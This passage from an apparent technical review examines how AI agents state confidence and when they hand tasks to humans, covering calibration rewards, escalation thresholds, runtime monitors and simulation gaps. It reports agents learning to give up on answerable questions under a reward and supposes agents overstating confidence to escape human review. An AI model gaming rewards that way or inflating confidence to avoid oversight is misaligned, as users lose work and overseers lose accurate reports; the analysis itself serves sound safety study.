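An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a three-billion-parameter model in three settings, which were without tools, with tools, and after training to use the tools. The training rewarded correct answers but not calibration. To keep the difficulty the same, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings, where the ideal confidence is low. The model's average confidence in each setting was as follows.

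| Tool and question set | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat a page that shares a few words with the question as support for its answer.

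That explanation is plausible, but the model used search for factual questions and code for mathematics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. Confidence of 87% in a wrong answer is still far too high.

They then trained three search agents, with three to seven billion parameters, to state calibrated confidence. One reward was Damani and colleagues' formula, and a second gave the Brier term a weight of 1/3. The third, the margin-separated calibration reward, pays

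- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²] for a correct answer
- −β₂c² for a wrong answer.

A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. These are the results for the smallest model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Brier term, weight 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
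| Brier term, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

Across three models and three question sets, the margin-separated reward always lowered ECE, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. ECE was still large, between 0.11 and 0.33. For agents that solved mathematics problems with code, the same reward lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024 problems.

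Xuan and colleagues credit the strict gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. But the reward with weight 1/3 also has such a gap, since a correct answer earns at least 2/3. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the new reward is the same formula on a different scale, with a Brier weight of β/(1 + β), which is 1/3 when β = 0.5. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward isn't proper. For example, when β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 67%.

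### When the agent gives up

The row with weight 1 has by far the best calibration and discrimination in the table, but its agent answers half as many questions correctly. If, out of every 100 questions, the agent answered 22.3 correctly and 9.1 wrongly at 100% confidence, and the other 68.6 wrongly at 0%, its ECE and Brier score would both be 0.091 and its AUROC would be 0.941. All three match the published figures, so the agent almost certainly reported either 0% or 100% nearly every time. It seems to have learned to give wrong answers with 0% confidence to many questions that it could have answered correctly.

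Damani and colleagues proved that an honest attempt should still earn more than giving up, but the advantage can be tiny. At a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average, and giving up earns 0. The agent also isn't honest yet early in training. If it has a 30% chance of being right but claims 90%, it earns −0.27 on average, so giving up looks clearly better. With a Brier weight of 1/3, the same attempt earns 0.11 on average, so trying remains worthwhile. This may be why the smaller weight protected accuracy.

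Studies disagree about how much training for calibration reduces performance. Damani and colleagues, using weight 1, found a loss of about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, also found little or no loss with a three-billion-parameter model. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that training for accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduces performance. Reports on such training should therefore give the success rate along with the calibration scores.

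When the weight is above 1, even an honest agent can do best by giving up. At weight 2, an honest attempt with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. When Tan and colleagues used this reward on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another.

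The log score has the same flaw because its penalties have no limit. If it replaces the Brier term, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the model guessed which of five options would come up next. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier reward guessed correctly 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score kept an accuracy of 59.5%, so models don't always learn to give up when the reward favors it.

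A developer can also choose a proper reward that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. If the true chance of success is 70%, reporting 90% instead lowers the average reward by 0.13, while reporting 50% lowers it by only 0.05. In theory this reward never makes giving up worthwhile, but accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics set was 33% with it, compared with 53% when training rewarded only correct answers.

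One way to protect performance is to apply the confidence reward only to the text the model writes after its answer. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It kept an accuracy of 62.0% and its ECE was 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 when the model learned to answer accurately and report its confidence at the same time.

### Confidence stuck on a few values

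Reinforcement learning can only strengthen confidence reports that the model sometimes makes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that before training, models reported confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model only reports 90%, 95% or 100%, and its true chance of answering a question correctly is 30%, training can teach it to prefer 90%, but it will not learn to report 30% until it happens to generate a lower number.

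In those experiments, a calibration reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but the models still mostly reported the same few confidence values. They had learned to match their confidence to their average accuracy without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by ECE alone, the training would have looked successful.

Hathidara's spread term is meant to keep confidence reports from collapsing to 0% or 100%, but it can push them toward the middle of the scale instead. In a test on recorded WebShop runs with a reward for ranking, this shift grew with the term's weight, and AUROC fell from 0.746 without the term to 0.556 at the largest weight.

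### When high confidence brings other benefits

The proof that a Brier reward leads to honest reports assumes that nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence. The spread term depends on it by design, and supervising confident agents less could unintentionally make the reward depend on it too.

Suppose that during training, an agent that reports at least 80% confidence may finish a task alone, while a lower report brings in a human reviewer. If the agent gets more reward when it works alone, perhaps because a review uses up steps or ends the run without credit, it has an incentive to report high confidence whatever its chance of success. An agent with a 60% chance of success that reports 80% instead of 60% lowers its expected Brier reward by only 0.2² = 0.04, so it gains from the false report if working alone adds more than 0.04 to its expected reward.

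If an agent's benefit from reporting confidence rises steadily, by a total of b as the report goes from 0 to 1, its best report is p + b/2, capped at 1, where p is its chance of success. A b of 0.2 would make the agent overstate its chances by 10 percentage points on every task where p is at most 0.9.

Neither Damani and colleagues nor Hathidara tested a reward of this kind, so we don't know how readily agents would learn to exploit it. A developer can reduce the risk by training the agent to report confidence in runs where its reports don't affect what happens next. If the developer wants the agent to experience reviews during training, they could instead bring in the reviewer at random, regardless of the agent's reported confidence.

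## Turning confidence into a decision to escalate

An engineer who receives a patch marked with 78% confidence can accept it or pay someone to check it first. *Escalation* means handing a decision or task to a human instead of letting the agent act alone. Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on the agent's chance of success and the costs.

Let p be that chance, L the cost of a failure, h the cost of human review, and e the probability that the reviewer errs and the task fails anyway. Letting the agent act alone costs (1 − p)L on average, and escalating costs h + eL. Escalating is cheaper when h + eL < (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

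p < 1 − e − h/L.

Suppose a review costs $50 and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. If a failure costs $1,000, the threshold is 93%, and the patch marked 78% should go to the reviewer. If a failure costs only $60, the threshold is about 15%, and the engineer should accept the patch unread. No single threshold therefore suits every task. Lin and colleagues trace the rule to Chow's work on classifiers that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, where the threshold also depends on the penalties and not on the model.

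### The 20 tasks again

The agent in the earlier 20-task example completed six of the ten tasks it rated higher and three of the ten it rated lower. Let a failure cost $50 and a review $25, and let the reviewer never err. The threshold is then 0.5. The four sets of confidence figures from that example lead to these costs:

| Confidence on the two groups | Tasks escalated | Failures | Reviews | Total |
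|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (raw) | 0 | $550 | $0 | $550 |
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 10 | $200 | $250 | $450 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 (recalibrated) | 10 | $200 | $250 | $450 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 (constant) | 20 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

The raw figures never trigger a review, and using them costs more than ignoring the agent's confidence and reviewing everything. The constant figure is calibrated, but it leads to the same decision for every task. Confidence figures save money only if they separate likely successes from likely failures and fall on the correct side of the threshold. The saving here is small, and one more failure among the ten tasks that the agent did alone would have eliminated it. A perfect forecaster would have escalated only the 11 tasks that failed and spent $275.

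The figures in the second row are 15 points too high, but using them costs no more than using the recalibrated ones because neither figure is on the wrong side of the threshold. If a review costs $15, the threshold rises to 0.7. The agent then does the first group without review because it reports 0.75, and the total is $350. With the recalibrated figures, all 20 tasks go to review, for $300. The constant figure gives the same result, so sorting tasks saves nothing at that price. For this agent, sorting saves money only when a review costs between $20 and $35, because the threshold then lies between the two groups' success rates.

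Someone who doesn't yet know the price of a review can average over all prices from zero to L. With a reviewer who never errs, the average cost per task works out to

(L/2) × (Brier score + failure rate).

This lets us express the Brier score in dollars. The raw figures cost an average of $21.63 per task and the recalibrated ones $19.38. The figures in the second and fourth rows both cost an average of $19.94, which is why they had the same Brier score even though one set is $50 cheaper when a review costs $25.

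Reviewers make mistakes. If their error rate e is 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.4. We then expect one of the recalibrated agent's ten escalated tasks to fail, which raises its total cost to $500, compared with $600 for reviewing everything. If the reviewer errs more than one time in five, none of this agent's tasks are worth escalating at $25 a review.

The value of e can also differ from task to task. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on one task and 45% on another, and the human would fail 60% of the time on the first and never on the second. With the original costs, the first task costs $40 if the agent does it and $55 if the human does. The second costs $27.50 if the agent does it and $25 if the human does. The agent should therefore keep the first task and hand over the second, even though it is less confident about the first. *Learning to defer* methods, which Lin and colleagues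 review, build this comparison into training, so that a system hands over the cases a human is expected to handle better instead of the cases where it is least certain.

### Risk–coverage curves and busy reviewers

An evaluator can show the effect of every possible threshold by plotting risk against coverage. *Coverage* is the share of tasks that the agent does alone, starting with those it is most confident about, and *risk* is the failure rate among them. The agent from the first section marks 40 patches at 80%, of which 32 work, and 60 at 5%, of which 3 work. Its risk is 20% at 40% coverage and rises to 65%, the failure rate of the whole set, at full coverage. An agent that reports 35% every time has an expected risk of 65% at any coverage. The reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64, so their curves would probably be not much better than this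 flat line.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so most kinds of recalibration don't change it. Lin and colleagues recommend examining the whole curve instead of one point on it. They also warn that the curve doesn't reflect the problems caused by stopping partway through a task, such as half-finished work.

When reviewers can take a fixed number of tasks and all failures are equally serious, only the order in which an agent's confidence ranks the tasks matters. Suppose reviewers have time for ten of the 20 tasks. The first three agents in the table all send the same ten, and four failures get through. The constant agent is perfectly calibrated but has to pick at random, so it lets through 5.5 failures on average. The raw agent is overconfident by 30 points, but this doesn't change which tasks it sends.

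Calibration becomes important again if failures have different costs. Reviewers should then take the tasks with the highest expected loss, (1 − p)L, where p is the agent's confidence and L is the loss if the task fails. A task with 90% confidence and $1,000 at stake has an expected loss of $100, so it comes before a task with 30% confidence and $50 at stake, which has an expected loss of $35. If the agent reports 99% on the first task, that task's expected loss appears to be only $10, and it drops below the second. When tasks arrive one at a time, reviewers can't rank today's tasks against tomorrow's. A manager can use a cutoff from past runs, such as the median confidence, but it will send too many or too few tasks to review if the agent's confidence levels shift.

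### Conformal requests for help

A company may want a guarantee instead of an estimate of costs. Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee without calibrated probabilities. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method that has a robot ask for help when too many plans remain plausible.

A customer-service agent might give a probability to each possible next action. An evaluator collects 99 past situations in which the right action is known, records the probability the agent gave that action in each, and uses the tenth lowest as a cutoff. In a new situation, the agent keeps every action whose probability is at least the cutoff. If only one remains, the agent takes it; otherwise, it asks a human to choose. With a cutoff of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.55 for rebooking, 0.30 for a refund and 0.15 for cancelling, rebooking and a refund both remain, so the agent asks.

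If the new situation resembles the old ones, the right action will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. This is because the probability the agent gives to the right action is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, and only ten of those places are below the cutoff. This holds even if the agent is overconfident, because the evaluator sets the cutoff from the agent's actual record. An agent that is bad at telling right actions from wrong ones will get a low cutoff, keep many actions and ask for help all the time.

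A 90 percent guarantee applies to all situations together, so the error rate can be higher than 10 percent in those where the agent acts without asking for help. For example, if the agent asks in 60 of 100 situations and acts alone in the other 40, all ten errors could fall among those 40, and it would be wrong in a quarter of them.

The guarantee is harder to meet in long runs. It requires *exchangeability*, meaning the old and new situations could swap places without changing the statistics. The steps of a run don't satisfy this, because each situation depends on what the agent did earlier. An agent that issues the wrong refund at step 2 may face a situation at step 3 unlike any the evaluator collected.

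Even if the guarantee held at each step, it would weaken over the run. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, the evaluator can only add up their risks, which bounds the total risk at Tα for T steps with an error rate of α each. At 10% per step, this bound reaches 100% after ten steps and is uninformative. Keeping it at or below 10% over 20 steps requires an error rate of at most 0.5% per step, and the evaluator needs at least 199 past situations before the method can rule out any action at that level.

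One way to avoid the problem is to treat a whole run as a single case. For each past run, the evaluator records the lowest probability the agent gave to a right action at any step, then uses these values to choose the cutoff. Runs on tasks drawn from the same source are much closer to exchangeable than steps are. But long runs often include a step where the agent gave the right action a low probability, which lowers the cutoff and makes the agent ask for help more often. Lin and colleagues also cite a method that sets the cutoffs for all stages of a pipeline jointly.

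### Why decisions during a run need more than p

The threshold rule assumes that a human can still rescue the task. That is usually true early in a run, but later it depends on what the agent has done. Lin and colleagues contrast an agent that has opened the wrong file with one that has sent an email to the wrong person. If both runs have a 30% chance of success, a human might raise the first run's chance to 95% but the second's only to 35%. With $50 at stake and a handover cost of $25, escalating the first run would then save $7.50 on average, while escalating the second would lose $22.50.

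The quantity that separates these runs is the *intervention advantage*:

A(h_t) = E[U | do(intervene), h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t].

U is the value of the outcome minus the costs, and h_t is again the run so far. A human should step in when A is positive. The "do" means that A compares intervening with not intervening in the same situation. Comparing past runs with and without human help would misleadingly make help look harmful, because people tend to step in when a run is already in trouble.

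The decision to escalate also depends on whether a human could still help after the agent's next action. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success, failure costs $50 and a handover costs $15. The threshold is 70%, so under the simple rule it should hand over now. But suppose its next action will show whether it is on the right track, raising its chance of success to 90% or lowering it to 15%. If that action is a harmless lookup, the agent should go ahead and hand over only if the chance falls to 15%, for an average cost of $9. If the action is an irreversible payment, a human can no longer help afterwards, and going ahead costs $20 on average, so the agent should hand over first for $15, even though its confidence is the same 60%.

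A company can also restrict irreversible actions in advance. For example, it might let an agent draft payments but never send them, however confident it is. Such a rule is crude, but it limits the damage when the confidence figures are wrong, as the evidence in earlier sections suggests they often are.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured intervention advantage directly by restoring agents' runs partway through and trying alternative actions from the same state. They then trained two predictors on the same features, one to predict failure and the other to predict the benefit of intervening. In ALFWorld, predicting the benefit instead of failure reduced regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, from 0.51 to 0.09.

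They also compared the two approaches on 300 new tasks, where handing over meant calling a stronger model. The controller that took account of the benefit of handing over did so on 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%. The one triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% but succeeded on only 37%, presumably because many of its handovers were on runs that the stronger model couldn't save or that didn't need saving. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. The results also may not apply to handing over to a human, who might know things about the task that no model in the experiment did.

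Stepping in can also do damage. Let r be the chance that an intervention rescues a run that would have failed, and d the chance that it spoils one that would have succeeded. Intervening changes the chance of success by

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only when p < r/(r + d). If an intervention rescues one failing run in ten and spoils one good run in five, it helps only when p is below a third. As long as r and d are the same everywhere, a threshold on p is still the right kind of rule. It stops being right when they vary from one situation to another, as they do for the wrong file and the misdirected email.

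*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines this trade-off using a language model as the critic that interrupts the agent. Interruptions consistently lowered the performance of agents that usually succeeded, in some cases severely. Agents that mostly failed gained only about one to three percentage points. Before deploying such a critic, the paper recommends running a small pilot to estimate how often it rescues runs that would have failed and how often it disrupts runs that would have succeeded. A human who takes over the whole task may rescue far more runs than a critic that only comments on it, so escalation may not be limited to such small gains.

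Stopping a run is the simplest intervention, and it can save money even if nobody takes over. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor to watch each run in progress, with a limit on false alarms. With a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results among the agent's outputs from 18.33% to 21.59%, with a false-positive rate of 13.64%. The last three percentages would follow from a test of 120 runs, 22 of which would have succeeded, if the monitor stopped three of those 22 and 29 of the 98 failing runs. This is better than stopping runs at random, though with only 22 successes the difference could be luck.

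### Asking a question instead of handing over

An agent told to buy a shirt, but not which size or color, only needs to ask for those details. In *clarification*, the agent asks for missing information and keeps control of the task, whereas in a handover someone else makes the decision. The two suit different kinds of doubt, since a customer can tell the agent which color she wants but probably can't tell it why a database query failed.

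A single confidence figure doesn't show that difference. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two figures at each step. *Action confidence* is the chance that the next action makes progress. *Request uncertainty* is how incomplete the user's request is. A score of 0 means the request is complete, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent had to ask the user for clarification when request uncertainty was 0.5 or higher.

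To create a ground truth, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld. A shopping request lost its colors and materials, and a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request and continued. He compared the method with two simpler ones in which the agent reported only action confidence. In one of them, the agent could see its earlier reports. Five models attempted 100 tasks for each combination of method and benchmark. The benchmarks also included the unmodified versions of WebShop and ALFWorld and a set of simulated websites called REAL.

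He scored the decision to ask with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of questions that were about incomplete requests) and *recall* (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives averages over the five models. Its last row is a calculation for an agent that asks about every task.

| Method | F1, household tasks | F1, shopping | Task success, all five benchmarks |
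|---|---|---|---|
| One figure, not remembered | 0.39 | 0.18 | 28.6% |
| One figure, remembered | 0.50 | 0.21 | 27.8% |
| Two figures | 0.68 | 0.46 | 27.0% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |

The second figure clearly made agents better at asking. But when half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That is about as good as the new method's F1 on household tasks and much better than its F1 on shopping. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, since always asking gets only 50%. The method's decisions were right 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% of the time on shopping, where it did no better than chance. One model, GLM-4.7, reached 72% on shopping. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of its shopping questions were about complete ones.

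The best threshold also differed between models. On household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A company that changes models would have to choose the threshold again.

Mean task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two figures. Matsnev calls this *capability dilution* and suggests that estimating uncertainty uses up reasoning that the agent needs for the task. In failed runs, he found agents debating at length whether the request was complete and then giving little thought to the action. The 1.6-point fall could still be chance, because each mean comes from roughly 2,500 runs and has a standard error of nearly one percentage point. GPT-5.1's drop on REAL, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is harder to attribute to chance. Its success rate on the ordinary household tasks hardly changed.

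Adding the second figure did not improve the first. GPT-5.1's action confidence exceeded its success rate with every method on every benchmark, and its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. With the costs in the 20-task example, an agent should keep only tasks on which its true chance of success is above 50%, but an agent that is 24 points too confident would keep any task above 26%.

Models can also ask too many questions. In a small simulated workspace, the models studied in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked for clarification on 82–93% of requests that were already clear. Each question takes only a moment to answer, but someone supervising dozens of agents would spend much of the day on questions the agents could have answered from context.

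Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which an agent asks the question whose answer is expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent, and only if that reduction is worth more than the interruption. For example, asking a customer about color is useful if a shop sells the right kettle in four colors, but if every suitable kettle is red, the agent has no reason to ask, however uncertain it is about the customer's favorite color.

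### Radiology cases with "I don't know" as an option

Medicine offers a direct test of whether models leave a decision to a human when they should. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) describes a set of difficult cases that the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India introduced in 2025. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases in that first version correctly and the best model about 30%, according to *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, The Decoder's report on the second version.

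RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases. For each case, sixteen models and a panel of radiologists either gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Different models led on other measures. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed the most cases correctly, almost as many as the radiologists. Muse Spark 1.1 led the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. The open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and often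 gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

Under this scoring, a wrong answer at full confidence scores 20 points less than a correct one, and "I don't know" scores 10 less, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. In practice, a missed tumor is surely more than twice as bad as a second reading. If an error were 20 times as bad as a handover, the threshold would be 95%, and the ranking of the models might be quite different.

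The score also doesn't necessarily reward honest confidence. If the penalty equals the reward at every confidence level, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming full confidence, because its expected gain grows with the confidence it states. In that case, the main score is a good measure of whether a model knows when to answer, but a poor measure of calibration. RadLE 2.0 tests only single diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether a model would ask for help in time during a longer task.

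The radiologists' result shows that e is not zero. Someone who answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got a quarter of them wrong would score 1,000, close to the panel's score.

### What reviewers miss

Many reviewers only check finished work, and their mistakes then consist mainly of accepting failures. If a reviewer misses a share m of the failures and never rejects good work, e equals (1 − p)m, and the rule becomes

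p < 1 − h / ((1 − m)L).

If a review costs $10 and a failure costs $50, escalation is worthwhile when the agent's chance of success is below 80%, assuming the reviewer catches every failure. That threshold drops to 60% if the reviewer misses half the failures, and to 20% if the reviewer misses three quarters. With a careless reviewer, escalation can therefore cost more than it saves, even on tasks the agent will probably fail.

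Seeing the agent's answer may make a reviewer miss more errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible shortcut.

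In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the researchers asked about confidence, people without AI averaged 30 on a 100-point scale and got 28% of answers correct, while people with AI averaged 76 and got 10% correct.

Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped only partly. In the third experiment, people saw a reminder of these stakes before every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while those without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as an agent's answer usually does on a reviewer's screen.

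Answering film trivia for a few cents is very different from checking a patch or an X-ray as a professional, and real agents are wrong less often than the AI in these experiments. Still, escalation relies on people who can say that they are unsure, and the experiments suggest that a fluent answer makes them less likely to say so. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports similar evidence from a study of chest images in *Radiology*. Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions and more likely to accept its wrong ones. Readers' expertise gave some protection, more than their confidence did.

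*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely ("approval fatigue"). They also lose track of what the agent is doing and get less practice at the work itself. Some experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

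Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many about earlier kinds of automation, so it makes a case for concern more than it measures an effect in people who review agents. One of the more concrete findings on lost skills comes from colonoscopy. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study in which doctors who regularly used AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4%. An observational study can't rule out other causes of the decline.

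In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking AI output more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully when they were short of time or trusted the system. This is roughly what the threshold rule recommends, and several said they checked less on purpose. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. People could also keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so their activity did not prove that they were overseeing the agent.

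So m depends on the threshold, and an evaluator who treats it as fixed will miss how the review rate affects reviewers. A lower rate gives them time to read properly, but if they see very few failures, they may stop expecting them. A higher rate should in theory catch more failures, but it may tire reviewers until they catch fewer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate pauses into the interface, rotating reviewers and having them practice to maintain their skills. They also note that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, which is a reason to withhold the agent's answer and its confidence until the reviewer has made a first judgment. A company can check whether such measures work by adding runs with known outcomes to the queue, and it can generate as many as it needs from simulated scenarios. If reviewers miss about half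 the failures, the company can estimate the miss rate to within ten percentage points by planting 100 failures.

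## Whether calibration measured in simulation holds in real use

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent reports 70% confidence on every request. In the simulator, half the requests are seat changes, which it completes 90% of the time, and half are refunds, which it completes 50% of the time. Its overall success rate is 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. After launch, four in five requests are refunds. The agent hasn't changed, but it now succeeds 58% of the time and is 12 points overconfident.

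Calibration therefore depends on the tasks, tools and limits as well as the agent. Xuan and colleagues found that a search tool made a model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code tool made it less confident in them. A company that allows more steps than the evaluator did will see more successes, since the runs that Raghu and colleagues resumed after a cutoff still had a 24% chance of succeeding on average. But some of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested were overconfident late in their runs, so confidence may be least reliable during the extra steps.

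### Correcting for a different base rate

After recalibration, the agent in the 20-task example reports 60% on half its tasks and 30% on the other half, and its base rate is 45%. Suppose real tasks are harder and it completes only 25% of them.

In the example, six of the nine successes and four of the 11 failures had the higher figure. If those shares stay the same, then among 132 real tasks, with 33 successes and 99 failures, 22 successes and 36 failures will have it. Only 22 of these 58 tasks succeed, so a report of 60% now means 38%. The general formula uses odds:

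c′ / (1 − c′) = c / (1 − c) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

c is the calibrated confidence in simulation, c′ is the corrected confidence, and π and π′ are the base rates in simulation and in real use. The odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.333 / 0.818 = 0.61, which is a probability of 0.38.

If a failure costs $50 and a review costs $25, the company should escalate a task when its chance of success is below 0.5. In simulation, the tasks the agent marked 60% did not need review. In real use, 36 of 58 such tasks failed, which would cost $1,800 without review. Reviewing all 58 would cost $1,450, so the company should now escalate them.

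The formula assumes that confidence among successes has the same distribution in real use as in simulation, and likewise among failures. This isn't true if the agent notices that the real tasks are harder. Suppose the agent marks five sixths of the company's tasks 30% and the rest 60%. The base rate is then 35%, but tasks marked 60% still succeed 60% of the time. The formula would lower that 60% to just under 50% and send those tasks to review unnecessarily. The company could detect this by counting the agent's reports. If the assumption held at a base rate of 35%, the agent would mark 47% of tasks at 60%, but here it marks only 17%.

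Tool failures can cause the opposite error. Suppose a payment service always works in the simulator but fails at random in one out of ten real runs, causing the task to fail. A calibrated 90% confidence should then drop to 81%. The base rate drops from 45% to 40.5%, so the formula gives 88%. This is too high because the formula assumes that the new failures, like the old ones, occur mostly in low-confidence runs, but an outage is just as likely to hit confident runs.

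The odds correction can still leave confidence well above the actual success rate. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) used 4,989 coding agent runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified. A program trained on nine of the models predicted how the tenth model's runs would end, and it stopped a run once its confidence reached 95%. In 235 runs by GPT-5-mini, it predicted success with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% of them succeeded. The odds correction lowered the average confidence only to about 93%, even though Cao used the model's actual success rate, which a company would have to estimate.

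For predictions of failure, the correction reduced the average gap across all ten models from 11 points to 4. Almost all of that improvement came from 25 predictions about one model. That model had no failures in the test, so the correction set its chance of failure to zero. These results are for an outside predictor, and the correction might work better or worse on agents' own stated confidence.

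### Real customers and simulated ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. If the simulated base rate were 77.8%, then by the odds formula, 80% confidence that was calibrated in simulation would correspond to a 67% chance of success with real customers.

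Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. These models were polite and tended to give all the details at once, while people wrote things like "Hi, I need help with a return" and left the agent to ask for the rest. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

A lower base rate doesn't fully describe the difference, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks that a GPT-4o agent had attempted five times each with simulated customers. They chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate was 50%. With people in the United States, the average fell only to 45.2%, but success on the tasks it had never completed rose to 30.8%, and success on those it had completed three times fell from 60% to 39.0%. An agent whose confidence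 matched its simulated results would be underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. The odds formula can't correct both because it moves every figure in the same direction.

Some of the rise on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because a task with a 30% success rate will fail all five attempts about one time in six. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall, because the agent averaged 68% on the full set of retail tasks with simulated customers, and unusual results should on average move back toward that figure.

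Success also differed between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. An agent that reported 45% confidence for every customer would be about right overall but too optimistic for the people it serves worst. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) recommends checking whether simulated customers in τ²-bench reproduce both the overall success rate and the kinds of failure that real customers meet.

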